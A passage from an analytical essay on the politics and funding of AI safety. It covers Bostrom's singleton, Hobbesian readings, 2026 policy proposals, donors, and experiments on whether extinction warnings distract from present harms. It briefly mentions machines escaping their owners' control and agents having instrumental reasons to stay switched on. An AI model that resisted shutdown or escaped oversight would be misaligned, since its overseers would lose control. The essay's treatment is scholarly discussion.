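*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could enforce such a halt. It could also prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control taxes, the allocation of territory and similar matters. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world republic, and even a moral code could count if everyone enforced it on everyone else. People under a singleton could pursue their own aims, as they do in a liberal democracy.

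A singleton is attractive because it could end arms races, just as a single owner of two competing laboratories would have no motive to hurry. Bostrom also gives the main liberal argument against it. When a country adopts a ruinous policy, some of its citizens can leave, and other countries can overtake it and show that there is a better way. If a singleton goes wrong, there is no other country to escape to or learn from, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever. Immanuel Kant rejected a world state on similar grounds in 1795. He expected it to become a soulless despotism and preferred a league of free republics.

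Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually, which is a forecast and not a recommendation. But his 2019 paper says that, as far as the vulnerable world hypothesis goes, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose safety on everyone else. The hypothesis gives no reason to require the consent of the governed, which a liberal would insist on.

MIRI's coalition would fall well short of a singleton, because it would control only AI, and the United States and China would remain independent. It would still have to be very hard to escape. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the proposal assumes that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone, anywhere builds superhuman AI with present methods, so a single country that refused to join could cause the catastrophe the coalition is meant to prevent.

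### Hobbes and the default condition

Nobody who thought markets should be left alone would close one of the world's most valuable industries, but liberal principles permit more intervention than one might expect, so the proposal alone doesn't show that the critique is wrong. Mill thought the state may restrict people to prevent harm to others, and in *On Liberty* (1859) he applied this to the sale of poisons. He opposed a ban, but wanted shopkeepers to record each buyer's name and address, the quantity, and the intended use. Tracking the sale of AI chips is much the same idea. Mill also warned that governments abuse the power to prevent crimes far more easily than the power to punish them, and this warning applies to Bostrom's policing, which is entirely preventive.

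A critic can also argue that harsh remedies confirm the critique. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes imagined people living without a government. They are roughly equal in strength, want many of the same things and have no protection from one another, so even the peaceful ones have a reason to strike first. Hobbes thought they could escape only by submitting to a sovereign strong enough to keep them in awe. Bostrom's default condition is similar, because self-interested actors have nobody to restrain them and the way out is a power above them.

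The political theorist C. B. Macpherson argued in 1962 that the people in Hobbes's state of nature were the competitive buyers and sellers of a seventeenth-century market society. If his argument also applies to Bostrom, then Bostrom has treated the way people behave under capitalism as human nature and concluded that only a Leviathan can control them. His illiberal remedy would then be evidence that he began with a liberal picture of humanity.

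Some of what Bostrom writes supports the Hobbesian reading. He calls this range of motives "recognizably human" and doubts that anyone can change it much. He imagines an action that would devastate civilisation if half of humanity took it, and guesses that half might take it to save less than 1 per cent of their income. He bases this on how little most people give to global charity, though he grants that they might sacrifice more to avoid doing harm. Elinor Ostrom, however, studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that local people had looked after for generations without a private owner or a state in charge. Her examples show that self-interest need not ruin a shared resource, although they come from small groups whose members could watch one another.

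But the reason Bostrom gives for the most intrusive policing is that some people would blow up a city even if it killed them, and such people are not economic men. Hobbes's sovereign rules by fear of punishment, which would not deter them. Bostrom also observes that a weapon that favours whoever strikes first would be much less alarming if the nuclear powers felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do, so he doesn't assume that states are natural enemies.

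We can test the Hobbesian reading by removing self-interest and seeing whether the argument for a common authority still holds. Suppose altruists run twenty laboratories, and a certain machine is too dangerous to build. If each laboratory independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one of them builds it is 64 per cent. Bostrom and two colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. Even altruists would need a shared rule, so the argument does not depend on economic man. Yudkowsky's argument depends on self-interest even less. He thinks that everybody dies whoever builds the machine, so even a completely selfish person who agreed with him would stop, and he wants force used to stop people who disagree.

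Some people who reject a market picture of human nature also recommend prohibition. Torres, who rejects economic growth, wants a moratorium on AI research, and Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, both on the American left, support one on data centres. This suggests that such remedies don't come from the market picture, but the evidence is weak. A national moratorium is much milder than an airstrike, and people can want one for many reasons, such as the price of electricity.

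A critic could reply that altruists and socialists also grew up under capitalism and absorbed its assumptions. But then nothing could count against the Hobbesian reading, because leaving AI to the market and banning it would both reveal liberal assumptions. To be worth testing, the reading has to predict something that could turn out false, for example that people who hold the doctrine will propose regulating, restricting or even bombing data centres before they consider changing who owns them. That prediction can be checked against what they have actually proposed.

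### Objections from liberals

Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* argues that supporters of free markets face a problem even if they oppose every restriction on AI. They usually say that government interference leads towards tyranny and that competition makes everyone richer. But leaders of the AI industry now say their products may create a "permanent underclass", and many of them, influenced by Bostrom, believe they are building the instrument of a world government. If these leaders are right, leaving them alone would itself impose a central plan on the world.

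Compact's main example is Dean Ball, who wrote the Trump administration's largely laissez-faire AI Action Plan. Ball calls himself a classical liberal and regards the state as a "tragic necessity". He is intrigued by the idea that AI might one day do much of the state's work, but his conservative side makes him distrust top-down projects to remake the world, including libertarian ones. He replied that he thinks a singleton is unlikely, and that the best precedent is the Industrial Revolution, which changed people's lives without their consent and turned out well in the end.

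Ball's reply weakens the argument considerably. If several companies stay close together, none of them can rule the world, and liberals can go on preferring competition. But if one company might gain a decisive lead, liberals' long-standing distrust of unaccountable power, whoever holds it, gives them a reason to intervene. They therefore need to know how likely such a lead is, which they can't work out from their principles.

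*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an entry in a contest for criticism of effective altruism, attacks Bostrom's remedy instead. It argues that a worldwide surveillance state would also be a powerful agent whose goals might differ from those of the people it serves. To prevent disasters far into the future, the state would have to stay in power, so it would have a reason to crush its opponents and keep its powers after the danger had passed. This argument applies the idea of instrumental convergence to a government. It should be most persuasive to people who worry that nobody can align a superintelligent machine, since they ought to worry about aligning a world state too.

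The same essay's alternative is faster progress. If every dangerous technology has an antidote, such as a cheap vaccine for an engineered virus, then drawing several balls from the urn at once makes it more likely that the antidote will arrive in time. If the urn holds one black ball and one white antidote, drawing one at a time brings out the black ball first half the time, while drawing both together always brings out the antidote with it.

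But an antidote also has to be distributed. A vaccine has to reach billions of people, while an attacker has to release a virus only once. For AI, the antidote would presumably be a reliable way to control superintelligent machines. If finding one takes ten years and building the machine takes five, doubling the speed of both means the machine arrives in two and a half years and the antidote in five, which is still too late. Speeding up only the work on control would help, and Bostrom recommends this too, calling it differential technological development.

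Some liberals put more faith in technology than in markets or governments, because they think power tends to follow technology. In *Anarchy as Architect*, MacInnes and colleagues trace this through the history of warfare. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite with bronze weapons could rule everyone else. Iron was common enough to arm large numbers of people, and rulers came to depend on them. Armoured knights shifted power back to small elites, until firearms made mass armies decisive. If freedom has depended on rulers needing many people, a constitution may not protect it for long once rulers can rely on machines instead.

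These liberals therefore propose developing technologies that protect people from one another and from the state. With encryption, for example, each extra binary digit in a key doubles the work of someone trying every possible key but adds almost no work for the user. Better vaccines and air filters would reduce the danger from engineered diseases, and with it the excuse for mass surveillance. These measures are liberal in every sense, but encryption can't protect a person from arrest, and the most capable AI still depends on data centres that very few organisations can afford. The measures also offer little protection against a machine that its owner no longer controls.

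### What governments and companies proposed in 2026

Most of the measures under discussion in the autumn of 2026 require much less of the state than Bostrom's remedies do. The White House accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29 requires almost nothing of it. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. This is weak even by liberal standards, since American law has required listed companies to publish independently audited accounts since the 1930s.

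On October 4 Trump chose the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*). A few weeks earlier he had said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*). That view may be the closest to Hobbes of any expressed that autumn, and it came from an opponent of regulation. Liberals have generally wanted laws that would work even under a weak or foolish president.

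New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is ordinary liberal regulation. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, but they remain private companies and decide what to build. OpenAI has asked for mandatory national rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on September 12, proposes three steps that require very different things from the state. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* lists them as embedded outside evaluators, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. A company can invite evaluators in without anyone's permission. Anthropic has promised to do so, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Coordination is harder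 because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output. The government would have to permit something like a cartel, which most liberals dislike, though Miller recommended one for AI on free-market grounds.

Global cooperation could mean anything from occasional meetings to MIRI's treaty, and the most that governments have agreed to so far is near the milder end. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The dialogue does not limit anyone's AI. The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. That hotline could stop a misunderstanding from becoming a war, but it did not reduce the number of missiles.

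Of these proposals, only MIRI's agreement would need coercion between states. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, considers using sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure against violators. Even this has a precedent that did not require a world government. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and the United Nations Security Council condemned the attack. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* says that its writers are "not policy experts", and no government has adopted the plan. People who hold the doctrine support measures ranging from voluntary audits to airstrikes, so the doctrine alone does not determine how liberal a remedy has to be.

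### Public ownership

None of these proposals would transfer an AI company to public ownership. Even MIRI, which would restrict what people may do with their chips, does not aim for common ownership of the chips. This fits what the Hobbesian reading predicts.

Public ownership of AI is not an outlandish idea. In 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal advised the American government that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run the most dangerous atomic plants, because the committee doubted that inspectors could police rival national programmes. The Soviet Union rejected a later version, but the plan came from the leading capitalist country. In 2025 Swiss public universities released a language model they had trained on a public supercomputer. In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argue that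 the United States should build its own AI systems and regulate private ones as public utilities.

Public ownership would remove the pressure from investors, and a public laboratory could publish more of its safety research. But the Manhattan Project, which was run by a government, showed that public ownership does not necessarily remove the danger. It would also not reassure Goldstein and Salib, whose defence of liberal democracy assumes that AI is privately owned.

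Supporters of a halt have another reason to leave ownership aside, even if they have no attachment to private property. If a superintelligent machine would kill everyone no matter who built it, a public laboratory is as dangerous as a private one, so Yudkowsky allowed no exception for governments. This reason does not apply to people who want development to continue more slowly. They expect somebody to own the resulting machines, and Amodei's three steps would leave ownership with the companies that have it now.

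## How money and social position shape AI safety communities

Critics who ask why so few people in AI safety propose public ownership often point to the field's funders and staff. Much of the money comes from technology fortunes, and some donors and staff own shares in the companies they worry about. The critics get only partial support from sociologists' studies of how the field recruits and what it publishes, and from political scientists' tests of whether its warnings draw attention away from other problems.

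### A community that produces its own knowledge

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology policy and China, began examining AI safety in 2022 with four colleagues at Princeton. They call the field an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They argue that effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk drew several overlapping groups together, and that the resulting community sustains itself because recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They looked at four places where this happens:

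- Forums and career advice: newcomers meet the ideas online, and organisations such as 80,000 Hours direct them to jobs, ranking problems by how important, solvable and neglected they are.
- Forecasting: members estimate when human-level AI will arrive and how likely it is to end in disaster.
- Safety research: much of it appears on forums without peer review, so others can build on it within days.
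- Prize competitions: sponsors pay for essays and ideas, often from people who do not yet belong.

A student might read a forecast that human-level AI is ten years away, ask a career adviser what to do about it, and take a job in safety research. Forecasters can then cite her papers, and later students can see from her career that they could do the same.

Prizes can shape the debate even when they reward dissent. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its estimates of the risk from AI. That was a generous offer to sceptics, but an entrant had to argue about a probability. Somebody who thought the fund should be asking who owns the machines would have found it hard to win. (FTX went bankrupt within two months.)

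The researchers also started from the FTX fund, using its grants to see who was doing this work, as Ahmed explained in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview for a philosophy podcast. They found that people came mostly from computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics and physics, with some philosophers, and that they had read the same few books. This starting point limits the study because a fund run by effective altruists will mostly support people they know, so a sample drawn from its grants will make the community look more unified than it is. The sample would probably miss someone like Hinton, who reached similar fears by another route.

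Ahmed found most of her interviewees earnest, and not all of them were effective altruists or longtermists. Her criticism is that the community is "not really challenging capitalism". Its members assume that companies will keep selling AI everywhere and that people will keep buying it, so they rarely consider not using AI for some purposes. This criticism fits much technical research, but not MIRI's campaign for a halt. Ahmed told Overthink that the people who want to stop everything are not particularly well funded. If so, donors favour the remedies that leave the industry running, which is a more precise charge than saying that the whole doctrine suits them.

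Recruitment and research also reinforce each other in climate science and cancer medicine, so the pattern alone is not a sign of error. It matters more whether a community notices when it is wrong. In 2024, Ahmed wondered what people who expected utopia or disaster within three to five years would say once that time had passed. The earliest of those deadlines falls in 2027.

When someone posted the study's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, the post drew three short comments. One reader found the text hard to read and could not see its main point. The poster replied that someone else had written the paper, and the last comment suggested that the site format abstracts better. Nobody discussed whether the thesis was true. A single thread proves little, but one might have expected more interest from a forum devoted to finding its own biases.

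LessWrong's design may add to the problem. According to *From paperclips to bombs*, a post about how the forum's discussion of AI risk has changed, moderators read every newcomer's first contribution before it appears, and members whose posts have won more approval cast stronger votes. These rules keep out a lot of rubbish, but they also give the most say to people whose earlier opinions were popular there.

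### What the academic literature leaves out

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who work at universities in Switzerland and Germany, studied academic papers rather than people. In September 2024 they searched the databases Scopus and Web of Science for work on AI and existential risk and found 233 records. They removed 45 duplicates, then narrowed the rest to 110 articles by reading the abstracts and to 81 by reading the full texts. At least two of the three researchers read each article.

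The review examined what 81 papers assume about the world in which a dangerous AI would appear. Nearly all of them, it reports, treat AI as an independent agent whose abilities simply keep growing. They hardly discuss who owns the data centres, where the chips come from, how much power the big technology companies have or what governments might do. One exception is a commentary by Leggett, the only paper of the 81 to deal explicitly with the interests of technology companies. Writing in an academic journal, Leggett makes the same comparison as Chiang, between out-of-control AI and the capitalist economy, and describes a corporate machine with "the single, overarching goal of obtaining a return to capital".

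How much the omission matters depends on what a paper is trying to establish. A proof that most goals give an agent a reason to stay switched on can leave out chip factories, but a forecast that superintelligence will arrive by a certain year needs to discuss them, because a shortage of chips or electricity could delay it. Bareis and colleagues found such forecasts and probability estimates throughout the literature, and they suspect that the numbers make speculation seem more authoritative than it is.

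Bareis and colleagues' method probably exaggerates the lack of political discussion. They kept only English-language articles whose main subject was existential risk, which would have excluded an article on monopoly in cloud computing. The databases they searched also omit the forums and most of the preprints where much of the debate takes place. Critch published his scenario of automated companies on a forum, and *Gradual Disempowerment* came out four months after the search. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that critics of the doctrine seem to publish elsewhere.

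Their account of American politics is less reliable than their count of papers. They write that the ties between Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Vice-President JD Vance helped to bring existential risk to the centre of policymaking, but these three were mostly opposed to the doctrine. Andreessen rejects it, and Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

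### Who pays for AI safety

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

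Other donors are giving more too. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $200 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna, more than twice as much as the year before. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026). Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) names Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as funders of research into whether AI threatens humanity. Tallinn has also invested in AI companies, backing DeepMind early and leading Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

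Moskovitz and Tuna have similar ties. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that their foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017, and that Moskovitz joined the same Anthropic round as Tallinn. His stake was worth an estimated $500 million by November 2025. Earlier that year, the couple had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle so that any profit would go to charity and to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

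This removes the personal gain but leaves an institutional one, because the couple's charities still have more to spend when AI companies rise in value. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announces that the foundation will receive part of the proceeds from such holdings, so funding for malaria prevention now depends slightly on the value of AI companies.

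Much larger sums may come from people who work at Anthropic. All seven of its founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026, and at that price the seven pledges would be worth about $38 billion together, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* That is nearly ten times what Coefficient had ever given away. The founders cannot easily spend shares in a private company, so much depends on when Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, connects the next wave of safety funding to those two listings.

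Some of this money will probably go to effective altruist causes, although Dario and Daniela Amodei have distanced themselves from the movement. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. Transformer, an AI policy publication that discloses Coefficient as its main funder, reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco early in 2026. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

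The same donors therefore pay for the research, some of the journalism and some of the outside inspection, while their fortunes or their charities' budgets rise with the industry. Redwood Research, one of the two groups whose staff investigated the Hugging Face break-in, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, as Stan notes. Its researcher co-wrote a report that embarrassed OpenAI, so funding from technology wealth did not make him lenient. But an equally serious failure at Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, would be a harder test for an inspector with this funding.

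### How funding can shape opinion without buying it

Grants can change the balance of opinion in a field without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 200 graduates are worried about AI. Half of them think the main problem is controlling the machines, and the other half think it is who owns them. A funder who finds the first problem more urgent gives grants to 40 people in the first group and 5 in the second. The recipients all sincerely hold the same views as before, but 40 of the 45 people who can now work on AI full-time, or 89 per cent, are in the group concerned with control. After a few years, a newcomer will find that nearly all the experts think control is the main problem.

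Few people decide which AI safety work gets funded. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety within several years, but that most of this money has to pass through a tiny number of advisers. According to the post, a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. An adviser who overlooks a line of research could therefore leave it without money, and grant applicants who guess what the advisers like will adjust their proposals to match.

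The advisers' blind spots need not be self-serving. Tuna, the field's largest donor, blames market competition for much of the danger and draws a liberal conclusion from this, that good rules would let private industry flourish. She told Forbes India that there is "immense competitive pressure" to advance the technology, and that managing the risks requires coordination between companies and countries. Her model is nuclear power, where she thinks earlier and more thoughtful regulation would have prevented the accidents that stalled the industry and would have left more room for innovation.

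Another hypothesis about the donors is that their more popular causes are a front. In Overthink, Ahmed recommends Gleiberman's distinction between a public effective altruism, which presents causes such as animal welfare and pandemic prevention to outsiders, and a core that cares about AI and transhumanism. Newcomers do often arrive through the less controversial causes. But the largest share of what Moskovitz and Tuna have given so far went to global health, including malaria and clean water, which is strong evidence that they don't support these causes just for show. The balance is shifting toward AI, though. In 2025, Coefficient gave $351 million to technical AI safety and field-building, about a third of its total giving of around $1 billion.

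The order of events also limits what money can explain. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were already writing about the danger of AI in the early 2000s, when hardly any funding existed, and rich people adopted their ideas later. The Singularity Institute later accepted donations from Thiel but remained small. Money explains much better why these ideas grew so quickly, and why some versions grew faster than others.

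### The politics of rationalists and effective altruists

If the doctrine expressed a belief in markets, one might expect its followers to be on the economic right. *From paperclips to bombs* describes LessWrong's members as leaning "progressive-libertarian". In the survey it uses, 56.5 per cent worked in computing, 67.1 per cent were atheists and 63.9 per cent accepted consequentialism, the view that actions should be judged by their results. The respondents were volunteers, so the figures may describe the forum's keenest users better than its wider readership.

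An average like "progressive-libertarian" can also mislead. It could describe a forum full of people who want low taxes and liberal social policies, or one split evenly between social democrats and libertarians, where nobody holds the average opinion. LessWrong has always had some social democrats and some libertarians, so the label is a poor guide to what a typical member thinks of private property.

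Effective altruists are further to the left. In a 2019 survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within the movement, about 72 per cent of respondents placed themselves on the left or centre-left, and only about 3 per cent on the right or centre-right. The survey predates the movement's boom and its loss of favour after FTX collapsed, and it included people who work only on poverty or animals.

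In the American party sense, most effective altruists are liberals, and many rationalists are liberals or libertarians. It is less clear whether they are liberals in the philosophical sense. A libertarian streak suggests a strong presumption in favour of freedom, but a consequentialist will override a right whenever the results are good enough, which Locke would not have accepted. The surveys are even less informative about economic liberalism. A person on the centre-left may want a generous welfare state and still assume that private firms should build AI, and survey questions about left and right don't measure that assumption. A movement with one member in thirty on the right is also unlikely to advance neoliberalism, in the sense of spreading markets into all of life.

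Occupation may explain members' views better than political party does. If over half of a forum's members write software for a living, they will tend to see a dangerous machine as an engineering problem. They also know people at the AI companies, may hope to work there, and have seen private firms build nearly everything they use. Ahmed mentioned salaries of around $400,000 for alignment work at Anthropic. Someone with those prospects can overlook the question of ownership without being paid to, because nothing in their work raises it.

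### Whether the doctrine serves the industry

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, explains why AI companies might find it convenient to worry about human extinction. If AI stays under control, the companies keep their profits, and if it escapes and kills everyone, profits no longer matter. Worrying about extinction costs them nothing in the near term, and paying for safety research makes them look responsible, whereas rules about discrimination, water use or the treatment of workers would cost them money now.

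This reasoning applies to the risk but not to the remedies. A company loses nothing when people discuss extinction, but it may lose a great deal if a legislature acts on the discussion. A better test is therefore what happens when legislators turn the doctrine into a bill.

California's SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety helped draft in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic dangers and made the developers legally liable for such harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's investment firm opposed it. Anthropic first asked for changes, then concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk supported the bill. The legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

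The doctrine's leading advocates wrote SB 1047, and most of the big firms opposed it. This counts against the theory that the doctrine exists to protect large companies from regulation. It also counts against the opposite theory, that big firms spread fear to get rules only they can afford to follow, since SB 1047 covered only very expensive models and so was a rule of that kind.

The coalition behind the bill also had economic concerns. One sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, campaigns against concentrated economic power, and the bill would have begun work on a public computing cluster called CalCompute. This was a much smaller step than nationalising OpenAI, but it shows that people worried about catastrophe could support public infrastructure when they had allies who cared about it.

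A milder Californian law, SB 53, passed in 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. That support is harder to interpret, because Anthropic already published such plans, so the law placed a burden on its rivals that the company had already taken on. David Sacks, then Donald Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. His hostility is in tension with the claim by Loi and colleagues that longtermism fits well with the current American administration's politics.

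The interest claim is stronger when applied to the companies' origins. Fear of a badly built superintelligence was among the reasons Altman and Musk gave for founding OpenAI in 2015, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build AI more safely. People who held the doctrine gave both organisations early money, and 80,000 Hours advertised jobs at both. Donors who sincerely wanted to reduce the danger may have helped to start the race that now worries them. Google already owned DeepMind when OpenAI was founded, so some race was likely anyway, but without this support two of the leading competitors might not exist.

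### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

AlgorithmWatch also complains that the doctrine takes attention and money from people AI is already hurting. El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* calls the doctrine an ideological distraction. El Louadi was following Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, who has long argued that talk of future machines draws attention away from the companies that control AI today.

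Loi and colleagues trace the problem to the arithmetic of longtermism. Suppose a project has one chance in a million of preventing extinction, and that the future could contain a million billion people. Multiplying the two gives an expected benefit of a billion lives, which no hospital or anti-discrimination law can match. Anyone who accepts the calculation will put preventing extinction first, however speculative the probability. Loi and colleagues add that the calculation treats a violation of someone's rights as one more quantity that a large enough number can outweigh.

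They are right about this kind of calculation, and many philosophers distrust tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. But the fear of AI does not depend on such calculations. If Hubinger is right that the chance that AI kills everyone is above 10 per cent, the expected number of deaths is over 800 million, counting only people alive today. To dismiss the fear, even someone who rejects longtermism entirely would have to show that Hubinger's estimate is much too high.

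Loi and colleagues argue, more originally, that longtermists neglect one path to catastrophe because it is harder to model than a misaligned machine. Violations of human rights can erode democracy, a weakened democracy may be unable to cooperate with other countries, and countries that can't cooperate may fail to prevent a catastrophe. Loi and colleagues admit they have no data on how common this bias is, but if they are right, a consistent longtermist should spend more on courts and a free press.

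Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of extinction make people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose one to fit the results.

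Participants were randomly assigned to read five headlines with short summaries about AI as a threat to humanity, five about harms such as bias and misinformation, five about its benefits, or nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

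The extinction headlines did make people more worried about extinction. They raised the rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim were true, ratings of present harms should have fallen among the same readers. Compared with people who read nothing, they changed as follows:

| Rating of present harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
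|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The only negative figure comes from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter somewhat less. But Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, and at the usual threshold about three of those would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the negative result fell just short of significance, and it did not appear in the larger third experiment. Only the rise of 0.18 in the first experiment was clearly significant after the correction, and it goes against the distraction claim.

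Participants also found present harms more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy groups and a campaign agency, reached a compatible conclusion by testing messages. They argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised people for long, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate the story to their own lives. People worry more about lost jobs and damaged mental health. If so, warnings of extinction are unlikely to distract many people from present harms.

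The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". It also observes that Hoes is unlikely to have been biased towards the doctrine, since she announced the result with a remark about "sci-fi doom". That is a fair point about her motives, but the post's conclusion is too broad. A participant can give two problems the same high rating, but a senator with limited time has to choose which one to work on. The experiments also measured opinions immediately after people had read a few headlines, and years of such headlines could have a different effect.

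There is less evidence about politicians. Loi and colleagues note that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich was later one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows access to the Senate, but not whether that access changed what the Senate discussed. California offers a rough check on whether debating catastrophic risk keeps legislators from addressing other AI issues. In the weeks around his veto of SB 1047, Newsom signed more than a dozen other AI bills, on subjects such as deepfakes and the labelling of AI-generated images. Legislators evidently had enough time to pass these despite the long fight over catastrophic risk.

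Money spent on AI safety can't also be spent on other causes. But if the doctrine had never existed, Moskovitz and Tuna would probably not have given Coefficient's AI budget to AlgorithmWatch. Their record suggests that more of it would have gone to malaria nets and clean water. So the people with the best claim to have lost money to AI safety may be poor people in Africa and Asia, whom the doctrine's critics seldom mention when they discuss funding.

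### Why the left was absent

Another possible cause of the field's outlook is that people who might have raised the question of ownership stayed away. Few socialists joined in when Bostrom and Yudkowsky took up Haldane and Bernal's old subject around 2000, and Lovely was still complaining of their absence in 2024. That left the debate mostly to programmers, philosophers and free-market economists, who were always likely to focus on machines, probabilities and incentives.

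Left-wing writers had reasons to keep their distance. Superintelligence sounded like science fiction, the people best known for predicting it were friendly with billionaires, and police forces were already using faulty face recognition. In 2015 the philosopher Amia Srinivasan reviewed effective altruism under the title "Stop the Robot Apocalypse". According to Ahmed's summary for Overthink, Srinivasan concluded that the movement made people feel they were contributing to radical change when they were really maintaining the status quo.

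Such criticism may have helped to make itself true. Socialists who hear that the fear of AI is a capitalist ideology have little reason to study it. The field then has few socialists and produces little work on capitalism, which the next critic takes as proof of the ideology. The AI safety community has also grown apart from the AI ethics community, which studies present harms. A network analysis of more than 6,000 papers found that researchers mostly stay within their own community, with few and fragile links between the two.

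The absence of people like Lovely and the influence of funding are hard to separate as causes, since a funder may overlook a kind of research because nobody applies to do it, and nobody may apply because the funder seems uninterested. But if absence was the main cause, the field's questions should change as such people join the argument. Newcomers who want to study ownership will instead get a hearing but not be paid for the work if the main cause was funding.

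Some people inside the field want it to become more political. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, written after a violent attack that the protest group PauseAI condemned, argues that a technical community sounded the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's anger into political action. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, also from Transformer, suggests that people worried about existential risk escaped academia's faults but perhaps also lost some of its strengths when they built their own research institutions outside the universities.

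Coefficient funds the publication that printed both articles, so the field's main donor tolerates criticism. But a technology billionaire could easily welcome a broader coalition and better scholarship. He would find it harder to fund research on whether private companies should own superintelligent machines, although Coefficient could afford it, with more than $1 billion to commit in 2026.

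## Whether harms blamed on rationalist thinking come from its ideas

Critics who think rationalist and effective altruist ideas are harmful in themselves often begin with Sam Bankman-Fried, another billionaire who donated to AI safety for most of 2022. He had promised to give away nearly everything he earned from FTX, but he was stealing from its customers. Critics also cite the far-right movement neoreaction, a handful of cult-like groups, and the man accused of firebombing Sam Altman's house in April 2026. In each case, something else, such as lax regulation, high rents, dependence on a few employers or mental illness, might have caused the same harm among people with quite different beliefs.

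### FTX

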